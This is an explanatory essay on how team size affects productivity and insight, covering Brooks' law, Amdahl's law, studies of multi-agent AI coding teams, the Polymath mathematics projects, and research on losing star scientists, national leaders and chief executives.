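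Brooks illustrated the law with three programmers who plan to finish a job in four months but take two months to do the first month's work. Nine person-months of work remain, and their manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, the other two complete two person-months of work, which leaves seven for a team of five. The five would finish about 4.4 months after the job began, while the original three would have needed five months. But Brooks concluded that the larger team would be just as late, because it would also have to divide the work again, redo some of it and test for longer. For him to be right, those extra tasks would have to take about three person-months.

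### The best size for a team

Suppose that a job contains 100 person-weeks of work that people can divide freely, and that each member must also spend half a week on each colleague. With n members, the job takes

T = 100/n + 0.5(n − 1) weeks.

| People | Weeks each spends working | Weeks each spends on colleagues | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
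| 50 | 2 | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The fastest team has about 14 people (√200), who spend nearly half their time dealing with each other. A team of 50 takes almost twice as long, which is slower than even a team of five. The best team size grows only with the square root of the job's size, so a job four times as large is done fastest by about 28 people, in about 28 weeks.

These results depend heavily on the half-week, which is an invented figure. If each colleague took up only half a day (a tenth of a working week), the fastest team would have about 32 people and finish in about six weeks. An organization that reduces the time needed to communicate with each colleague can therefore use more people and finish sooner.

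### Steps that have to wait

Even if communication cost nothing, some steps would still have to wait for others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If s workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose one person can do a job in 100 days, and 10 of those days are serial work that can't be divided. Ten people need 19 days, about five times as fast. A hundred people need 10.9 days, about nine times as fast. Even a million people would need the 10 serial days, so no team can be more than ten times as fast as one person.

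The hundred people could instead do a hundred such jobs side by side and finish all of them in 100 days. Throughput would rise a hundredfold, but the latency of each job would not change. They could also take on a bigger job. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that the divisible part of a job often grows with the resources available, while the serial part stays much the same. If the serial part still takes 10 days and the divisible part grows to 9,000 days of work, the hundred people finish in 100 days what would take one person 9,010. This is probably why large organizations are much better at building things too big for one person than at doing one person's job quickly.

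### Whether more people make a late project later

Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law. In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter he added in 1995, he reviewed the later evidence. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a medium-sized software project in which newcomers took time to learn and existing staff took time to train them. They found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later, and it was safer to add them early. Stutzke reached a similar result with a simpler model, which he tested against a real project that had slipped, doubled its staff and still met its original schedule. Brooks still stood by his law as a rule of thumb.

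McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that managers usually cannot tell whether extra staff delayed a project, because they don't know when it would have finished otherwise. He cited a survey in which business software projects overran their schedules by 120% on average. A project that seems to be three weeks from completion may need six months, which gives newcomers time to become useful. He also thought it absurd that a project only two months old should need a month to train new members. But he accepted that every project reaches a point after which adding staff does harm. A critic in *Communications of the ACM* considers Brooks' law a description of bad management, in which someone adds people without reorganizing the work.

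Better management does not seem to remove the limits entirely. Barry Boehm studied 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace, and found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A project of 1,000 person-months should take about 25 months, with an average of 40 people. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of the time given by this formula, however many people worked on it. OS/360 seems to have been an exception. Its 5,000 person-years of work would imply a minimum of about six years, but Brooks's figures cover only four. The formula may not hold for a project that large. Brooks still listed OS/360 among the systems that showed how costly and inefficient brute force was.

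There also seems to be a limit on how fast a team can grow. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can add about 30% to its staff each year, according to Brooks's note to his book (in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*). At that rate, a project would take almost nine years to grow from 100 people to 1,000.

### One chief designer

Brooks wanted very few people to design a system, so that all its parts would follow the same ideas. He recommended Harlan Mills's proposal for a "surgical team" of ten. A chief programmer designs, writes and tests the program. A deputy discusses the design but cannot overrule the chief. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolmaker, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

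A surgical team helps its best member get more done, but it does little to make the group think more deeply than that person. It also reduces the need for coordination. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, but if they work in 20 surgical teams, only the 20 chiefs, who form 190 pairs, have to agree on the design.

Small teams are too slow for the largest systems. Brooks imagined ten programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, whose productivity rose by another factor of seven because they had fewer people to talk to. Even they would have needed ten years to build OS/360. For such systems, he recommended that a few architects specify what users will see and that many others work out how to implement it.

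Brooks had learned this from a mistake. The manager of OS/360's ten architects told him that they would need ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said that his people could do it on time, with the architects coordinating, and that they would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, which was as long as the architects had asked for. Having fifteen times as many people clearly did not make the work fifteen times as fast. The quality was also much lower, and Brooks estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging. Nobody knows how the architects would have done by themselves.

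### Modules and interfaces

A team can also reduce its need to talk by designing the product differently. On OS/360, every programmer had a copy of a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages, because Brooks wanted everyone to see everyone else's work. The computer scientist David Parnas instead recommended that programmers build modules, each with its own data and a fixed set of operations, and hide everything else. Other programmers could then use a module without knowing how it worked inside. Brooks called this a "recipe for disaster" in 1975 but later conceded that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong" (Brooks, 1995).

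Dividing a project into modules can make it much faster. Suppose that the 50 people in the earlier example form ten groups of five, and each group builds one module. Members deal only with the four others in their group, while each group's leader also deals with the nine other leaders. A leader spends two weeks working, two dealing with the group and 4.5 dealing with the other leaders, so the project takes 8.5 weeks instead of 26.5. The fastest possible team without modules needs 13.6 weeks.

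A standard interface can bring the same benefit to groups that never meet. IBM's System/360 computers came in about nine models. Their internal designs were quite different, but all followed one specification. An engineer who kept to the specification did not have to ask what the designers of the other models were doing.

But somebody has to decide where one module ends and the next begins, and the rest of the work depends on that decision. Brooks warned that hiding a module's details can cause errors when its users misunderstand what it does. Group leaders may also need leaders of their own, and layers of management bring further losses.

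### Output per head in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change to their code, so researchers can measure how much each member of a team produces. Two well-known studies reached opposite results. One of them, published by Scholtes and colleagues in 2016, analysed 58 major projects with more than 30,000 developers and 500,000 changes in total. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), the study found evidence of a strong Ringelmann effect, in which output per developer fell as teams grew, and pointed to the growing burden of coordination as one cause.

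Sornette, Maillart and colleagues found in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts* (2014) that output grew faster than the number of contributors. The paper's subtitle includes the equation "1 + 1 = 2.5", which would mean that doubling a team raises output per person by a quarter. They noted that electronic communication lets open-source developers interact with little effort. Maillart and Sornette continued the dispute in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a reply to Scholtes and colleagues.

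Differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement, and *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) examines how biases in measuring productivity affect such results. One source of error is whom researchers count as a member. Suppose 100 people contribute to a project during a year, but only 20 in a typical week. Dividing a week's output by 100 makes the project look unproductive, even if the 20 work very well together. Counting only active people can produce the opposite error. In a busy week before a release, more people contribute and each makes more changes, but the extra people may not have made anyone more productive.

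Both results could also be right for teams of different sizes. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* cites a study by Murić and colleagues in which output grew faster than team size among projects with fewer than 20 contributors. It also describes a finding that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from the rest, an arrangement fairly close to Brooks's surgical team. All of this evidence concerns throughput, and counting changes does not measure their quality.

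### AI agents that divide a task

AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can build a team from copies of a single model. The members are then equally able, so the best member is no better than the average one, apart from luck. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. The teams either had a coordinator, talked among themselves, did both, or worked separately until the end.

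| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst kind to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative; for example, the best teams raised the score for financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory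 that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

Averaged across all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse where a single agent scored above about 45%, except for the best teams at office tasks. They gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, but estimated that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to reach the same performance. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

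*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, which were mostly independent in one version and mostly dependent on each other in another. As the law predicts, teams gained the most speed on independent tasks and hardly any on the most serial ones. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median team was 0.88 times as fast, so teams were usually slower than one agent. Agents in these teams overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished. But the teams lost less time waiting for slow members, because others could take over unfinished work.

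The best number of agents is still unclear. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number from 1 to 32 and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Each person's workload in the 100-week example also falls at first and then rises. But total token use kept rising with team size, and tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality, so eight may not be the best size. Wu and colleagues also built a "surgical team" of agents, which matched other designs on quality and cost but took longer. But unlike Brooks's chief programmer, who writes the program, its central agent assigns and combines other agents' work.

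*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a manager agent directed two, four or eight others. With eight, the agents changed more files, but the manager divided the work less carefully and the extra changes did not bring steady progress. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly models teams of people who direct agents. Each person's agents create more work for colleagues to integrate, so in the model large teams become less efficient as agents improve. The model predicts that five engineers with agents can match 50 without them, but this comes from theory rather than measurement.

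Teams of AI agents look less impressive when a single agent can use as much computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. One reason is that an agent's message cannot contain more information about the question than the agent had, and may well contain less.

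*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result for longer tasks. OpenAI's coding tool Codex built whole programs, with and without permission to delegate parts to other agents. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests that the programs passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. In one set of tasks, the teams had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for a single agent, because the tests checked each module separately. In another set, the teams had no early lead because the tests ran the whole program, and nothing worked until an agent had joined the modules together.

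Delegation helped more on hard tasks, but the benefit shrank with newer models. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers instead told a single agent to examine the original program's behavior thoroughly before trying to reproduce it.

| Model | Single agent's score on hard tasks | Gain from delegating | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
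| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With the oldest model, giving a single agent one sentence of advice produced most of the benefit of a team and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for the team. Without the advice, the agent stopped as soon as its own checks passed, even though many of the hidden tests still failed. The newest model worked longer before stopping, so a team had less room to improve on its results.

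Lyu and colleagues also let single agents and teams work for many hours on three of the hard tasks. The team finished clearly ahead on one, a program that displays the differences between files, even at equal cost. The single agent did better on another, a compiler. Part of the teams' advantage may have come from their more modular code, which a single agent can also write. On the file-difference program with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. In these long runs, single agents typically wrote one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

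## Whether more people produce deeper insight

Adding people to a project usually gets more work done, but it is less clear whether a group can produce an insight that none of its members would have had alone. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented Einstein's theory of general relativity, because he "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level".

The claim is that an average physicist's chance of inventing the theory was so small that having ten thousand of them would hardly help. If each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 per year, ten thousand physicists would have a 63% chance of inventing it within a year. If each had a chance of one in a billion, they would need about 100,000 years on average.

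This calculation treats the insight as a single step. In Lorge and Solomon's model of two-stage puzzles, a group does much better when different members can each supply part of the solution. The value of adding people therefore depends largely on whether average people could take the separate steps towards a deep insight and would recognize a good step when somebody took it.

The best evidence that deep insight depends more on exceptional individuals than on the number of people would be problems that many capable people failed to solve until one person succeeded with tools everyone had. The best evidence against this would be groups of ordinary researchers solving problems that had defeated the leading experts. A discovery by one person is weak evidence, since somebody would have been first even if all researchers had been equally likely to make it.

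### Diminishing returns to research

Economists study a related question, which is how the total output of research depends on the number of researchers. They often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), slightly rearranged, it is

growth rate of technology = θ × N^λ / A^β,

where N is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ describes how much extra researchers add at any given time.

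If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only ten times as fast (100^0.5 = 10), so each researcher achieves a tenth as much as before.

The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will explore between nine and ten ideas, a hundred will explore about 63, and a thousand will explore practically all of them. Increasing the number of researchers a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, therefore increases the number of ideas explored only about tenfold. Coordination would help a hundred researchers, who could agree to take one idea each, but it would not help a thousand, because there are only 100 ideas to explore. λ could also be below 1 for other reasons, such as a growing profession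 having to recruit less able people.

Nobody knows λ very precisely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. At 0.10, a hundred times as many researchers would produce only 1.6 times as much, while at 0.85 they would produce 50 times as much. Several of the estimates rely on counting patents, which vary enormously in value.

Data on long-run growth can't settle the matter, because when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a well-known estimate of β for the whole economy, 3.1, assumes that λ is 1. But a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.55 would fit steady growth equally well.

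That estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort was rising while output per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. The economists calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Duplicated effort can't fully explain why chips didn't improve faster with 18 times as many researchers. If the problems had not become harder, the extra researchers should have sped up progress unless they contributed nothing. The equation implies that each doubling became 18 times as hard if λ is 1, or about four times as hard (√18) if λ is 0.5, in which case duplication accounts for the rest. It would be surprising if the problems had not become harder. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that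 chips had already doubled in density about 25 times, which made them more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s.

Even a precise value of λ would be of little use for measuring depth, because a profound discovery counts the same in the equation as many small improvements that add up to the same growth.

### Large and small teams

Studies of scientific papers come somewhat closer to measuring depth. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) cites work by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) and others finding that papers by larger teams tend to get more citations. But citations measure how much other researchers use or notice a paper, and a large team has more members who can publicize it.

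Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans therefore tried to separate papers that change a field's direction from papers that develop existing ideas. They used a "disruption index", which depends on whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite the earlier work it built on. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R is the number that cite a reference but not the paper. It ranges from −1 to +1. If eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite it along with its references and ten cite only its references, the index is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3.

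Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and reported in 2019 that small teams were more disruptive than large ones. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), also compared papers that the same author had written in groups of different sizes. This comparison is the most relevant here because it holds at least one member's ability fixed. But authors choose which problems to work on alone and which to take to a large team, so the choice of problem could explain any difference between the papers.

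Critics argued that the result came from the way the index works. Larger teams cite more references, and a paper with more references is more likely to share one with the papers that cite it. If the paper in the example had cited more earlier work, the counts might have been four, six and thirty. That would lower its index from 0.3 to −0.05, though its ideas would be no less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli adjusted for the number of references and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive.

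Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that these critics had counted citations for only five years after publication. Small teams' papers take longer to attract citations. When Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with citations from ten years or more, small teams again looked more disruptive.

The length of the citation window does not seem to explain the whole disagreement. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or indefinitely. But this test may favor large teams, because random deletion can remove the earlier work that mattered most to a paper, while a single author with a short list has presumably kept it. Huang and Xie themselves describe the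 test as a way to diagnose the index, not to identify the effect of team size.

They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. A randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper scores higher than an ordinary one 98% of the time on the new index, compared with 73% on the old one.

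Part of that success may be due to famous papers getting many citations. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, 100 of which also cite a particular reference, and 100 other papers cite only the reference. The paper's score for that reference is (900 − 100)/1,100, or 0.73. If it had only ten citations, one of which also cited the reference, its score would be (9 − 1)/110, or 0.07. So the new index also rises with the number of citations, and larger teams tend to get more of those anyway.

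Huang and Xie also report that Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. A few huge collaborations can greatly raise such an average, since one paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the average for 468 papers. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that important discoveries come mainly from people working alone.

Like research on the c-factor, both sides of the debate about disruption compare teams with other teams, not with their own most capable members. Nearly all of the teams also have far fewer than ten thousand people.

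### The Polymath projects

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to find out whether a large group could do mathematics together in public. He invited anyone to help him find a simpler proof of a case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* explains the theorem in terms of tic-tac-toe. On an ordinary board, deleting the three squares of a diagonal makes it impossible to win. As the number of dimensions grows, one has to delete a larger share of the squares to prevent a win, until almost none remain. A proof already existed, but it was so long and its methods so difficult that most mathematicians, including Gowers, could not follow it.

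Gowers hoped for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, participants were supposed to share incomplete thoughts instead of going away to do calculations in private. Gowers did not plan to divide the problem into separate tasks.

The group proved the full theorem in 37 days, rather than just the special case, using a very different approach from the one Gowers had suggested. This is decent evidence of strong synergy, because Gowers, a Fields medalist, had not managed to make his own ideas work. But he had not spent those 37 days working on the problem by himself, so the group's advantage might partly be extra time.

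The group was also fairly small and more capable than average. Science News counted 27 participants and more than 800 comments, and Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people who had made notable contributions. They included a high-school teacher, Jason Dyer, and another Fields medalist, Terence Tao. Once a promising approach appeared, only a handful of people pursued it, and Gowers knew all of them personally. One of them, the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell, said he had to think for four or five hours a day to come up with a small idea or question.

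*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) counted more broadly and found 118 people who had posted by July 2009. The most active 10%, or about 12 people, wrote about 80% of the posts. Posts were equally concentrated in three of the four later projects it studied. But a few posts by occasional participants changed the direction of the work, and *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) cites an analysis that found almost everyone in the first project had contributed something influential.

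Progress on harder problems seems to depend on fewer people. The mathematicians also ran "mini-Polymath" projects on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues) found that a few people dominated the research projects much more than the Olympiad ones. It also warned that the rules, which encouraged quick comments, may have made it harder to reflect at length. A group whose members had more time to think alone might therefore do better than Polymath did.

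The eighth project shows most clearly what individuals and the group each contributed. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved any such limit without assuming an unproven conjecture. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes what followed.

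| Date | Source of the result | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 |
| End of May 2013 | Small improvements by several people | 59,470,640 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath, first phase | 4,680 |
| Late October 2013 | James Maynard | 600 |
| May 2014 | Polymath with Maynard, second phase | 246 |

The group reduced the limit by a factor of about 15,000 in a few months, far more than Maynard did, but it did so by starting from Zhang's method and improving each part. Perhaps one or two dozen people participated actively. They worked in what Tao called a production line, in which one team's better estimate gave the next team a better starting point. The resulting paper was 163 pages long, and nobody had to understand all of it during the research.

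Maynard, who had recently finished graduate school, avoided working on anything too close to the project. He returned to an idea he had tried several months earlier and made it work. His proof bypassed the hardest part of Zhang's argument, which the group had spent months improving. The two largest conceptual advances, Zhang's and Maynard's, therefore came from individuals.

The group had some ideas of its own, though. In the second phase it tried to prove a stronger result that depended on an unproven conjecture. The proof required a measure of the method's efficiency to exceed 2, and steady improvements had only raised it from 1.845 to 1.951. After several weeks the participants found a new trick that raised it to 2.018.

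Other projects achieved less. Gargiulo and colleagues report that about six of the first 16 had led to peer-reviewed papers by 2021. The fourth, on finding large primes, published a partial result but did not beat the best existing method. The seventh, on a conjecture about how heat spreads through a triangle, stalled when its first ideas failed and people lost interest. The fifth worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of +1s and −1s. According to the Polymath wiki, activity stopped by the end of 2012, but the project's results contributed to a solution that one exceptional mathematician, Tao, found in 2015.

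Some of the world's best mathematicians took part in the Polymath projects, so those projects did not test average mathematicians. CrowdMath, a program inspired by Polymath, comes a little closer to such a test. MIT PRIMES, which runs research programs for school students, started it in 2016 with the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics school. *CrowdMath* (2026) reports that several of the program's projects have produced papers in mathematics journals. However, the organizers choose problems they consider approachable. The program therefore shows that groups of less experienced people can make discoveries, but not whether they can make deep ones.

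### Inherited tools and simultaneous discoveries

Even the breakthroughs of individuals depended heavily on other people. Zhang combined a method by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım with techniques that four other mathematicians had developed in the 1980s. Einstein began thinking about gravity and acceleration in 1907, but did not know the mathematics he needed to describe curved space and time. In 1912 he asked Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate, for help. Grossmann introduced him to Bernhard Riemann's geometry and the calculus that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had built on it. Einstein and Grossmann published a preliminary version of general relativity in 1913.

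So depth is partly collective, because each generation's best thinkers start with tools that earlier generations made. But the ten thousand physicists would inherit the same tools, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same mathematics. That mathematics did not lead everyone to the same theory. The physicist Gunnar Nordström, for example, developed a simpler rival theory of gravity that predicted the wrong orbit for Mercury.

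Simultaneous discoveries are better evidence that insights do not depend on one exceptional mind. Tao found essentially the same method as Maynard at about the same time, although his numerical results were less precise. If Maynard had chosen another subject, mathematicians would probably have had the method anyway. Such coincidences also involve the duplicated effort that lowers λ. Participants in the eighth Polymath project solved a problem about the best choice of a function, then learned that other mathematicians had already solved it.

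But Tao and Maynard are both exceptional, and Maynard later won the Fields Medal too. The fact that they both had the insight shows that at least two people could have it, but not that many average mathematicians could. Larger populations contain more exceptional people, but AISafety.info's example excludes this advantage by making all ten thousand physicists average.

Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory of general relativity in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and the mathematician David Hilbert began working on it too. By November both were close to the final equations, and historians still argue about how much Hilbert had worked out independently. At least one other person was apparently capable of the last step, but Hilbert was among the greatest mathematicians of his time and had learned the main ideas from Einstein.

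## How much organizations depend on star individuals

The eighth Polymath project relied on two advances that individuals made, but a few famous discoveries cannot show how much organizations in general depend on their most capable people. A more systematic test is what happens when an organization loses one of these people. An organization whose ability lies mainly in its structure, meaning its procedures, records and division of labor, should do almost as well with somebody else in the job, while one that relied mainly on the person who left should do worse and not recover.

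This dependence is hard to measure because people rarely leave at random. A chief executive may resign because the firm is already failing, and the failure would then look like a result of the resignation. Economists therefore study sudden deaths and dismissals unrelated to performance.

Even a perfect study of this kind measures only the difference between the lost person and the replacement, plus the disruption of replacing them. A firm with two equally brilliant designers might suffer little from losing one, even though it depends completely on brilliant designers. Another firm might lose a fifth of its output when its best member leaves and still produce far more than that person could have alone. These studies therefore test dependence on stars, which is related to strong synergy but distinct from it.

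### Unequal output

In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who had published n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². By that rule, about 61% of authors publish only one paper and about 6% publish ten or more. If nobody publishes more than 100, that 6% writes about 45% of all papers. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued that output is similarly lopsided among entertainers, politicians and athletes, and that the normal curve describes it badly.

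The shape of the curve affects how hard a star is to replace. If ability follows a normal curve, a large organization should have a good substitute, because the average gap between the best and second-best person shrinks as the group grows, from 0.63 standard deviations among six people to about 0.26 among 4,200. Under Lotka's rule, the most prolific author in a large group typically has about twice as many papers as the next, however large the group is.

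But output can be much more unequal than ability. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that publishing a paper requires several skills, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a result and knowing when to stop. If output is the product of eight such skills, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 25 times as much (1.5⁸).

Luck can have a similar effect when success brings resources. Suppose two equally able scientists start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's share of the papers so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so half the time one will have at least three times as many papers as the other.

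Stars also get credit for work that did not entirely depend on them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied leading American life scientists who had, on average, published 139 papers, received about $11 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health, and worked with 47 coauthors. Some of those papers would surely have appeared without the star.

### Scientists who died or lost their posts

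Azoulay and colleagues tried to find out how much these scientists had contributed to other people's work. They identified 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They tracked the scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and compared them with similar coauthors of stars who had not died. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%. Their output of papers written without the star also fell, though by somewhat less. The decline took three or four years to become clear and there was no sign of recovery, which makes grief an unlikely explanation.

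The stars seem to have mattered mainly as a source of ideas. Coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2% of their output, while those who worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those elsewhere. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the funding agency did not lose more either. The decline was steeper if the star's work was heavily cited, but not if the star was especially well funded.

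A loss of 5% to 8% across 47 coauthors equals the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to whatever the star would have written. Most of the coauthors' work still continued.

Whole fields of research cope better with losing a star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died. After the deaths, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these subfields than expected from similar subfields whose stars had lived, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although this increase could be due to chance.

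The newcomers' papers were also disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Outsiders had apparently not wanted to challenge the stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. After a star's death, fewer newcomers arrived if the star's collaborators were close-knit or held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals.

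So a star can be very valuable to close colleagues and still hold back a field. This gives some support to the view that structure matters more than individuals, but anyone with a promising idea can enter a field, whereas most organizations have to find and hire a star's successor.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed some facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run, whereas losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Dismissing stars did much more harm than dismissing other scientists.

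The departments kept their posts and their place in the university, but this did not restore their earlier quality. One likely reason is that good scientists attract other good scientists. People may matter less by comparison today, since research relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, as Waldinger points out in a summary for LSE.

### National leaders

A head of government is rarely the ablest person in the country, but no one else's decisions affect so many people. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because those might be a response to a country's troubles. They tested whether economic growth changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries.

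Suppose that growth varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation σ, and that one compares the average of the T years before a death with the average of the T years after it. The variance of the change is

2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ),

where θ is the effect on growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders' quality, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor. If leaders do not matter, θ is zero and only the first term remains.

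Jones and Olken estimated θ at about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This effect is large but hard to detect. A country that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% richer after a decade than it would have been. But if σ is 4 points and T is five years, chance alone produces changes with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and differences between leaders raise that only to 3.3.

The effect appeared in autocracies, most strongly where no parties or legislature constrained the ruler. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies. This fits the idea that a well-designed structure makes an organization less dependent on one person, but the test included few deaths of democratic leaders and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also counts changes for better or worse, and an autocracy depends on its leader partly in the sense that nobody can stop a bad one.

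### Chief executives

The death of a chief executive can also move a company's share price sharply in either direction. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examines 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around a sudden death, the share price fell by an average of 1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%.

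| Sudden deaths | Average change in share price over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |

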